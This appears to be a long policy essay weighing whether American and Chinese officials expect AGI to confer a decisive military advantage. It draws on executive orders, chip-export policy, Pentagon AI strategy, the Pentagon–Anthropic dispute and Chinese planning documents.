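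Trump's executive orders repeatedly use the word "dominance". In November 2025 he ordered the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science, and wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). A month later, in an order on national AI policy, he wrote that leadership in AI would promote American "national and economic security and dominance across many domains" (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). The second order comes closest to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage.

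This wording still falls some way short of claiming that AGI would give a decisive military advantage. It says that leadership will "promote" dominance and security in "many" domains, which could mean semiconductors, cloud computing and drug discovery. Trump also uses "dominance" for things that are clearly not control of the world. His June 2026 order on cybersecurity promises to enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). The word "both" implies that these are separate goods, because AI dominance would already include national security if it were expected to settle every military question.

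In his memorandum of October 2024, Biden warned of "losing ground", while Trump promises dominance. The tone has changed a great deal, but neither president claimed in the public text that AI could defeat a nuclear power.

### Why "Super Intelligence" is not superintelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The text of the order is not evidence that the American government expects machines far more capable than people, though a reader of Aschenbrenner or an analyst in Beijing could take the new term as an official announcement that it does.

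The simplest reason is that Trump defined Super Intelligence as whatever existing federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set. This definition includes film recommendation programs and spam filters. The law firm Wiley Rein stresses in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies covered.

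The order's reasons for the term "superintelligence" also don't show that the White House expects AGI to give a decisive military advantage. Trump writes that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. His examples are science, medicine and human creativity, and he says the technology will "amplify human ingenuity", which describes a very good tool. On 4 December he gave a simpler reason, that "it's not artificial, it's super", and called this "a much more accurate term". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports the remarks.

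Trump also had a political reason to want a more attractive name. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Trump likes renaming things, and had already tried to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and the Department of Defense the Department of War. He has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, which suggests that he treats the term as a test of loyalty. The change had almost no downside for him, and he would have had much the same reasons to make it if he expected AI to stop improving next year.

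Officials have used the new name as if it meant the same thing as "AI". Giella found that the State Department describes one of its projects as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times later on the same page. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and six of the twelve projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, seems to have taken the term more seriously than the White House does. He said Congress would use it only for a model that had reached the high bar of superintelligence or was close to it.

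The name could become better evidence, because Trump told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a new legal definition for Congress. If Kratsios proposed one that covered only systems beyond human ability and attached powers or money to it, that would show the administration expects such systems. But Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council six days before the order suggests otherwise. According to Wiley Rein, he spoke of economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that could hold back innovation.

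Earlier writers on AI gave "superintelligence" a specific meaning, and the order has made it harder to tell what an American official means by the word. A Chinese translator who reads "Super Intelligence" in a federal strategy may not know that the term can include film recommendations.

### A morally binding accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump gathered the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House to sign a one-page accord on safety. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and mentions possible future "laws or regulations" without specifying any. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei called the accord "a start", and Sacks said the companies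 were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord was a response to a run of safety failures, so it is better evidence of Trump's views on accidents than of his views on China. But it also bears on whether he believes AGI would be decisive, because it left the companies that would build an American AGI to police themselves. No president has trusted a company's moral commitments to govern the design and custody of nuclear warheads. If Trump thought one of these companies might soon own the means to disarm a nuclear power, it would be strange for him to rely on what he called "tremendous self-policing".

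Someone who believes AGI would give a decisive military advantage could still defend the accord by arguing that government control would slow the companies down, and that winning the race matters more than who controls the technology. Trump said something close to this in Ireland. The argument would be more convincing if he had done the other things such a person would do to win the race, above all keeping American computing power away from China.

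### Selling chips to the other side

Trump began his second term with a policy much like Biden's. The 2025 Axios column describes his approach as higher tariffs and strict controls on sales of products such as Nvidia's best chips. By September 2025, his administration was somewhat looser than Biden's had been and required Nvidia and other chipmakers to give the government a share of what they earned from sales to China.

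Through 2025 and 2026, the United States kept some export controls on China but did not withhold everything it could. Tuquero noted in January 2026 that Washington still restricted exports. Chan said in June that the controls were still limiting Chinese laboratories' computing power and slowing them down, at least in the near term. During the week of Trump's May summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported that the question of which advanced technology China should be able to buy "divides Washington". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, argued against letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips.

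Krishnan gave the administration's main reason for selling chips to China, which is that every chip a Chinese company buys from Nvidia is one it does not buy from Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier. Huawei then has less money for research, and China takes longer to make good chips of its own. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made a related argument, calling the export controls "a failure" that only gave China more incentive to develop its industry. Huang has a financial interest in selling chips, but Beijing's behaviour gives the argument some support. It had just told its own technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia, which it would have had less reason to do if the purchases only helped China.

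Amodei had answered the argument earlier that afternoon, at the same conference. He said that selling chips was self-defeating even if market share was the goal, because Chinese companies would use the chips to improve their models, which compete with American ones for customers. The same reasoning applies to older chips. Anthropic competes with those Chinese models, so he also had a commercial interest.

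Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different periods. The chips help Chinese laboratories at once, while the damage to Huawei builds up over years. Suppose that for the next three years sales would put Chinese AI three months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and after that six months behind. Suppose also that an official is certain AGI will be decisive but doesn't know when it will arrive. If the official puts the chance of AGI within three years at *p*, then sales change China's expected position when AGI arrives by 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) months, which is zero when *p* is two thirds. The official should want to sell the chips if *p* is lower than that and stop the sales if it is higher.

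These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the sales sped China up by six months now and slowed it by three later, the official should stop them whenever *p* was above one third. If Beijing would replace Huawei's lost revenue with subsidies, America would get no later benefit and the official should never allow the sales. Still, the example shows that chip sales are hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is both decisive and close, but compatible with a belief that it is decisive and ten years away.

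The government's share of the revenue is harder to explain in this way. Axios pointed out that it takes money that American technology companies could have used to build faster, which makes little sense in a race for market share and even less in a race for survival. It makes sense if the president regards access to China as something valuable that he controls and should charge for. That is how he treats tariffs, and it's probably the best description of his chip policy as a whole. If he had expected the loser of the AI race to be at the winner's mercy, no percentage of Nvidia's sales would have been worth the risk.

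States sometimes trade with a rival they fear because of greed, pressure from companies or inconsistency. Inconsistency is a plausible explanation in Trump's case, since he imposed tariffs of 145% on China, reduced them, reopened trade talks and then threatened to end them. Still, the case for preventive war requires a leader who believes that AGI would give a decisive military advantage, and believes it firmly enough to accept great losses. A leader who disregards that belief when a trade deal is available doesn't hold it that firmly.

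### The advisers who worry about danger

The people around Trump do not all agree with Krishnan. In July 2026, Axios' *Three big AI trends collide* described "competing factions" in the administration and a vigorous debate among top officials about much stricter oversight. Anthropic's new models, Mythos and Fable, had changed their minds. In June the government had restricted both for nearly three weeks over security concerns, using export controls and letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. One official said the controls had been effective in getting Anthropic to work with the administration.

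Officials were now considering rules for laboratories to follow before releasing their strongest models, and a new body to vet those models, perhaps with other countries as members. They had also begun to discuss restricting Chinese access to American models, but those talks were very preliminary, with little agreement about what would work. An insider who speaks to the different factions told Axios that AI was already deeply integrated into both countries' intelligence services and militaries and would change "the nature of warfare".

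Holding back the country's best models for three weeks shows that some officials think today's AI is dangerous enough to justify a real sacrifice. But they were worried about what people might do with these models, and they acted against an American company. Someone who believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the rest, and that the lead was only a few months, would have considered those three weeks a major loss. They probably wouldn't want foreign governments on the body that vets American models, either. These officials seem more worried that AI will spread dangerous abilities widely than hopeful that it will give the United States a decisive advantage.

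It is also hard to say who they are. Krishnan and Sacks publicly argued for market share, while the officials who pressed for stricter controls in July mostly spoke anonymously. The named people who argued most insistently for keeping chips from China, such as Coons and Amodei, were outside the administration. Some advisers may privately hold the stronger belief about AGI, and they would have good reason not to say so.

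Bessent's position falls between the two groups. In May he told CNBC that the United States and China would set up some kind of protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because America was ahead. He was using the lead as bargaining leverage, which is consistent with expecting it to last for a while but not to end the competition.

The stricter officials won less than they had hoped for in July. In September Trump rejected new safety rules three times, Kratsios told the Security Council that the world did not need new institutions for AI, and the companies signed their one-page accord. But Trump put a new Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, giving the security agencies a larger part in AI policy than they would have had under Sacks and Krishnan alone. By early December the task force had announced guidance on compliance.

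## What do the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies plan for?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first". His six-page memorandum sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. It doesn't use the term AGI. Hegseth writes that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future". He expects a great change, but over ten years, and the race he describes has no end point, like the White House's race for market share.

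The strategy centres on seven projects, each with six months to demonstrate something to its intended users. One tests new ways of fighting with and against AI, and another builds AI agents to help commanders with tasks from planning campaigns to striking targets. GenAI.mil, the most visible project, gives three million soldiers and civilians access to commercial AI models. The only project about deterrence aims at "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", a phrase too vague to show what the project would do.

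Two of Hegseth's instructions would be odd if he expected AGI to be decisive. First, he wants the armed forces to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. That is very fast for the Pentagon, but by then China's armed forces could have studied the same models for up to a month. An official who thought a company might soon build the means to disarm a nuclear power would want it long before the public had it. Second, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If he means alignment in the technical sense, AI that reliably does what its owners intend, this is defensible for office software but would be reckless for a system that could defeat every other country. Still, some people who expect such a system would take that risk rather than let a rival build it first.

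He does use the word "decisive", but to describe how quickly the armed forces learn and adopt AI. He also mentions special projects in classified annexes, so any plans for AGI may be in those annexes.

Two weeks later Hegseth issued the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), which sets priorities for the whole department. It mentions AI once, as an example of a technology that could help arms factories produce more, and doesn't mention AGI. Its aims are to defend the United States and its hemisphere, deter China, make allies pay more and rebuild the arms industry, and Hegseth promises peace "for decades to come". He says the goal is "not to dominate China" but to keep a balance of power that China can also live with. It would be strange to plan for decades of balance if he expected AGI to let one country dominate the other within a few years. Two weeks earlier, though,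 he had promised "Military AI Dominance", another sign that the administration uses "dominance" loosely.

Diplomacy may also have shaped the wording. According to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, internal debates about China during trade talks reportedly delayed the document. The public strategy is normally a summary of a longer secret one, but CSIS could not tell whether this administration had written a secret version. The absence of AGI from the public document is therefore good evidence of what Hegseth wanted to tell the public, but weaker evidence of what his planners think.

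In their annual threat assessment, released in March 2026, the US intelligence agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", note its use in combat and describe China as "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). None of these claims is about a decisive advantage. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, had used nearly the same "defining technology" phrase two weeks before the assessment's release, which suggests that it is common in Washington. Wang (2026) explains in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* that the assessment covers the coming year, so an analyst who expected AGI in 2029 would have little reason to include it.

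### The committee Congress ordered

Congress asked the Pentagon about AGI directly in December 2025, when it passed *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual law that authorises defence programmes. The section gave Hegseth until 1 April 2026 to set up a committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force.

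The committee has to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study how advanced AI would affect American commanders, and write a policy for adopting and controlling it. It must also assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by adversaries and propose defences. Congress did not tell the committee to build AGI or to assume that China was trying to build it. Congress also did not define AGI, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used a definition from IBM.

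The Senate bill *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (Rounds, 2025) first proposed the committee in July 2025, with a focus on AGI alone. By December its name had become "AI Futures", though AGI remained among its duties. ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, counts the provision among its wins, so outsiders were at least partly behind Congress's request to the Pentagon.

In *The NDAA*, a commentary for LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by 30 June that Hegseth had set up the committee or that it had met, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce either step. They also point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Busy members could hand the work to subordinates with less power. If the Pentagon's leaders thought AGI was about to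 decide the balance of power, they would hardly need Congress to require them to meet four times a year. But they may be meeting in secret, as Sullivan's planners did. The public part of the report should be better evidence than anything the Pentagon has published so far.

Banks has pressed Hegseth to take the committee seriously. In a March letter, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asked whether AI might become good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, and whether this could give one side "an enduring AI lead over the other". This is the central premise of the dominance doctrine, but he put it as a question and wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow. He also asked how China might sabotage American AI development, and whether the United States could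 detect AI projects in secret Chinese data centres. These questions make sense if a decisive lead is possible, and Banks evidently didn't think the Pentagon had already answered them.

In June, House member Pat Harrigan proposed something more ambitious. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon, with war games, a team to track Chinese progress and research on countermeasures. The Pentagon would also study the value of running its own secure, centralised project to develop AGI. This revives the commission's idea of a Manhattan Project, but would have the Pentagon study it before anyone funds it. Harrigan defined AGI in more military terms than most writers do, as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide range of fields, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement.

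His proposal was an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. As of mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate's was still a committee draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). One legislator's amendment shows that the idea has supporters in Congress, but it is little evidence of what the generals who would have to carry it out think.

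Lawfare reports that the 2026 law also directs the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and codes, to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The guidance would help a company facing ordinary industrial espionage as much as one close to building AGI.

### What the money buys

Most of the money goes to existing weapons and technology. Describing the Pentagon's work with AI, autonomy and automation, Axios (2026) reported $13.4 billion in the department's 2026 budget blueprint. The AGI committee received nothing, and its members have to find staff and funds elsewhere in the department.

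The $13.4 billion is small beside what the Senate wants to spend on older kinds of weapon. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $47.2 billion for additional munitions, about three and a half times as much. It also lists $35.6 billion for air and missile defence and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. The committee explains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that military operations in 2026 had shown how shallow American stocks of munitions were. It singles out drones, ships and nuclear forces, among other areas, for extra money, but not AI as such.

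These senators are planning for a long war in which both sides use up missiles faster than they can make them. They may still think AGI could be decisive. Missiles take years to build and would be needed if AGI came late or never, while a committee of existing officials costs almost nothing. One would expect this budget from people who consider AGI a possibility worth studying but would not rely on it.

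Low spending on AGI research is weak evidence of what officials believe, since Hegseth plans to rely on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into American AI. Spending to counter a rival's AGI is better evidence, because no company will pay to find secret Chinese data centres or to defend American command systems against the AI running in them. The law requires the steering committee to estimate the money, people and computing the Pentagon will need for AI, so its report may give a first indication of how much officials value that defence.

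### The argument that speed of adoption matters more

Many people who write for military officers think having the best model matters less than how well an army uses the models it has. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), which the National Defense University published in September, is the fullest recent version of this argument. Emily Goldman is a cyber strategist at the National Security Agency, and Robert Grossman directs a data-science centre at the University of Chicago. They think armies racing to deploy AI are in "the wrong race" and should seek "analytic superiority". This means being better than the enemy at collecting data, building models from it and using those models in weapons and decisions, while disrupting the enemy's attempts to do the same.

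Their best example comes from Ukraine. Russian jamming cut the radio link between Ukrainian drones and their pilots, so in 2024 Ukraine gave the drones software that locks onto the target's image and steers the drone over the last stretch without a pilot. The basic technique dates from the 1970s and didn't need a frontier model. Ukraine's lead lasted about a year, until Russia regained an advantage in 2025 by controlling its own drones through fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed and didn't need a frontier model either.

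Grossman and Goldman write that AGI "does not provide advantage in warfare; analytic superiority does", and that a working model in the field always beats a better one in the laboratory. They say good models can fail to reach soldiers because of poor data, weak computers or inadequate training, and because the people who build a model in an army usually belong to a different organisation from those who would use it. They cite Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who made the same case in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*.

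How quickly each military adopts AI could matter more than which country leads in research. Suppose American companies release each new level of AI seven months before Chinese ones, roughly the average gap Epoch AI found. If the Pentagon takes twelve months to field a model and the Chinese military takes four, Chinese troops get that level of AI after eleven months, one month before American troops. If Hegseth achieved his 30-day target, American troops would get it ten months before Chinese troops. Faster fielding would therefore gain the United States eleven months, more than its seven-month research lead.

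The calculation assumes that each level of AI is only somewhat better than the last. If a new model could do a decade of weapons research in a year, an army with excellent procedures and last year's model would be at a serious disadvantage. Grossman and Goldman hardly discuss this case, because they treat AGI as passing tests written for AI models. Their criticism of benchmarks is fair, but Aschenbrenner's argument depends on what automated researchers would invent. Grossman and Goldman also note that smaller models could find some of the critical security flaws that Anthropic's Mythos found in the spring. This supports their view that a "good enough" model is often sufficient, although recognising a flaw that another model has already found may be easier than discovering it.

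They criticise Hegseth's strategy for its devotion to the "latest and greatest" models and say the Pentagon risks "racing toward AGI" while its adversaries win by better analysis. The first complaint is fair. The second is harder to support, because Hegseth never mentions AGI and much of his memorandum is about removing the obstacles they describe. He wants to rank projects by speed and impact, make someone in each armed service responsible for AI, and override officials who refuse to share data. "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said in a speech that Air University reported, and he proposed to measure the speed of deployment. He told senators that if the United States was better than its adversaries at using AI, "it's going to give us an advantage", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Both he and his critics treat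 AI as something that helps armies win if they use it well, but they disagree about whether soldiers need the newest version.

The Pentagon has adopted AI more slowly than its slogans suggest. Its generative AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the other two models were added on 31 August, almost nine months later. A task force now places AI specialists in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to help them use the system, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Oversight is further behind. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its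 ten posts by February 2026. These vacancies suggest that the Pentagon did not expect to take charge of AI far more capable than its own staff.

### New names and new models

After Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The department said that the office's mission had not changed and that existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts called the new term more aspirational than accurate. The office still mostly helps the armed forces buy and use software, as it did before the renaming.

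The defence press now also covers superintelligence in the older sense. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published in *Defense One* the day after Terrill's article, says that some experts expect it as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. Officers who read this may take AGI more seriously than Hegseth did in his strategy, which is now almost a year old.

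The strong hacking abilities of 2026 models had a clearer effect on policy, though much of the visible response came from outside the Pentagon. In a May letter, Banks praised officials for managing the "novel security threats" from models such as Mythos (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). He sent it to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and State, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, but not to Hegseth.

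According to Basumallik and colleagues, Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security gave the Pentagon 120 days to change its buying rules so that it could quickly adopt "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". The Pentagon also had 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, which it must now review every year because AI is changing so fast. Trump evidently thinks the best models matter to the armed forces. By asking for several suppliers, he also guarded against depending on one company, a danger the Pentagon had just been arguing about in court.

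### The quarrel with Anthropic

In his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to avoid models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. This led to a public dispute in February with Anthropic, one of the companies that won Pentagon awards the year before. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's October report *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

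The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, but as of mid-November the ruling still stood.

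The Pentagon was willing to lose some access to one of the world's best families of models rather than accept a supplier's conditions. It kept defending the designation after Mythos had shown how good Anthropic's models were at finding security flaws, so it knew what it might be giving up. Because the Pentagon took that risk, its actions are better evidence than a speech would be that Hegseth values control over AI more than having every leading model.

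The Pentagon gave up little by being stubborn, though, because Google, OpenAI and xAI were all willing to supply it, and it could replace one excellent model with another a few months behind. It might behave very differently if only one company had AGI and the next was years away.

The dispute also doesn't show whether Hegseth expects AGI. The two sides were arguing about weapons and surveillance that are possible with today's AI. An official who thought AGI would be decisive could not let a private company decide how to use it, and so would have rejected Anthropic's terms. But so would an official who saw AI models as ordinary supplies and thought a contractor had no right to set such terms. If the California court was right about retaliation, politics also explains part of the decision. The punishment fits the view of AI as ordinary supplies a little better, because an official who believed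 Anthropic might soon build a decisive weapon would have more reason to take control of its models than to drive the company away.

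## What do China's leaders say and do about AGI?

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the Politburo, the two dozen officials who lead the Chinese Communist Party. The published summary is mostly about the economy, but it includes one sentence instructing officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), a term that may not mean AGI here, to create an environment for innovation and to guard against risks. The sentence matters more than any company's announcement because the few people who could order a Chinese AGI programme were at the meeting.

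### What the Chinese words mean

*Tongyong rengong zhineng* is the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence". But *tongyong* can also mean "general-purpose", and it appears in the Chinese names of General Motors and General Electric. Chinese engineers call the model behind a chatbot a *tongyong* large model because it handles many kinds of task, whether or not it matches people at most of them. So the Politburo could have been telling officials to pursue human-level AI, or just to take ChatGPT seriously.

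A month later Beijing's city government published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, covering computing power, data, applications and regulation. One heading treats large models as an example of the technology, so the city was evidently using the term for systems that already existed. This makes the modest reading of the Politburo's sentence more likely, although city officials may have broadened the term to help local companies.

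Chinese has clearer terms for more ambitious ideas, such as *qiang rengong zhineng* (强人工智能, "strong AI") and *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能, "superintelligence"). English terms can also be misread. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new US-China dialogue on "superintelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was using the Trump administration's name for all AI. In *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua had announced the same talks as a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

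### What the plans and speeches ask for

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It described AI as a new focus of international competition and called for its use in many fields, including command, war-gaming and equipment in the armed forces.

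Xi told a Politburo study session in October 2018 that AI was a strategic technology. He compared it to the lead goose of a flock, because progress in AI pulls other industries along behind it. That comparison fits a technology that spreads through an economy better than it fits a weapon. At another session in April 2025, he told the Politburo to stress self-reliance and practical applications, and admitted that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies.

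The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure adoption, not progress toward AGI, so China could meet them without building it. Officials whose promotion depends on such figures have an incentive to put AI into factories and hospitals.

The current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) continues in this direction. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that one of its major priorities is "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). Embodied AI is also a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around American export controls, above all in semiconductors. Chan says in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that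 Chinese policymakers aim not to achieve AGI but to use AI to "turbocharge" many parts of the economy.

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, goes further, writing that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. His paper appears in a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). His claim is too sweeping if the Politburo's sentence counts, but it describes the documents' emphasis well. Lu thinks AGI could reshape "even international power configuration" and calls it a strategic asset, but he doesn't mention weapons.

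Another paper in the collection, by Qi Haotian, discusses how a stronger state might become able to destroy a weaker one's nuclear forces, but Qi attributes this danger to AI-assisted reconnaissance and strike systems, not to AGI. The scholar who discusses AGI leaves out nuclear weapons. So even these two Chinese scholars, who write in English for a foreign audience, don't make the link between AGI and nuclear weapons that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on.

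Qi notes that Xi has also repeatedly called for the "intelligentization" of the armed forces. China's generals may be blunter than the civilian documents about what they expect from AI. The civilian documents tell ministries and provinces what to do. If Xi had ordered a secret AGI programme, the State Council wouldn't have described it in a plan meant for every county government.

### Four ways to read Beijing

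*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the most careful recent attempt to work out whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy and still-developing mix of all four. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it is "not the North Star" for China's AI community as it is for Silicon Valley's, and may never be.

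That comparison is between China and American companies. The two governments differ less. Krishnan measured the AI race by market share, Hegseth measures it by speed of deployment, and China's AI Plus initiative uses adoption rates. An official could switch between these measures without changing their view of AGI.

Among other analysts, the most common view is that China wants to spread the use of AI and has little interest in AGI. On the Brookings podcast, Chan called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also thought it unclear whether Xi and his colleagues, who had not made AGI a national target, even wanted it.

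The advisers' doubts bear on the first of the five beliefs a leader would need before attacking a rival's programme, that AGI is near. But the essay is more than a year old, and AI has improved a lot since. An adviser who thought language models would stall in 2025 has had good reason to reconsider.

A second possibility is that Beijing is hedging. According to Lu, the government declines to bet on "the extreme breakthrough of a single technical route" and builds computing networks, data systems and testing grounds that would be useful whichever route succeeds. On this reading, the Politburo's sentence and state support for a few AGI institutes are small precautions in case AGI proves important. Biden's officials seem to have reasoned similarly about chip controls.

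China may also be a fast follower. Its best models have stayed within months of America's. One way its companies keep up is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. Chan accepts that the campaigns are serious but thinks they cannot explain all of China's progress, since Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations. Following is a sensible strategy only for a government that expects to be able to copy the leader's most important advance, and does not expect the leader to stop others from catching up.

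The last reading is that China is quietly racing to build AGI. Its best-placed supporter is Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he doubts that China is really uninterested in AGI and says its position behind the United States is not a deliberate strategy. Heads of top Chinese laboratories have complained openly about their shortage of computing power, and some have said they may never catch up. Remler also said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Anthropic's Mythos "to the point of despair". Their despair suggests that they see themselves as competing.

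Remler has strong evidence about what Chinese engineers want but much less about Xi. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about reaching AGI, and their engineers would be unhappy about falling behind regardless of what the Politburo thought. Remler gets more support from R. David Edelman, who said on the same podcast as Chan that the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic" in China than in the United States. But Edelman was speaking of technological and economic rivalry in general, and he also thinks Beijing is pursuing applications.

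Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that people in Washington are so sure AGI will be transformative that they wonder whether Beijing's talk of applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Beijing's public silence about AGI can't rule this out. Suppose a government secretly racing to build AGI would talk only about applications 60% of the time, and one that was not racing would do so 95% of the time. An analyst who began at even odds and then heard only about applications should lower the chance of a secret race from 50% to about 39%, so the analyst would also need to look at what Beijing does.

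### Computing power, laboratories and exports

Pursuing AGI the way American companies do takes an enormous number of chips. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. Microsoft's spending that year was about four and a half times Alibaba's planned annual average. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026. Sheehan adds that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion, compared with about $20 billion for the leading Chinese AI companies that had gone public.

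A government that thought AGI would decide its survival could make up much of this difference. One per cent of China's annual output is about $190 billion, more than ten times what Alibaba plans to spend in a year. Beijing hasn't spent on that scale, which is the best evidence that it isn't racing to build AGI. But money alone would not close the gap, because American controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy at any price and Chinese factories can't yet make enough. Chan cites both constraint and choice as causes and doesn't try to separate them.

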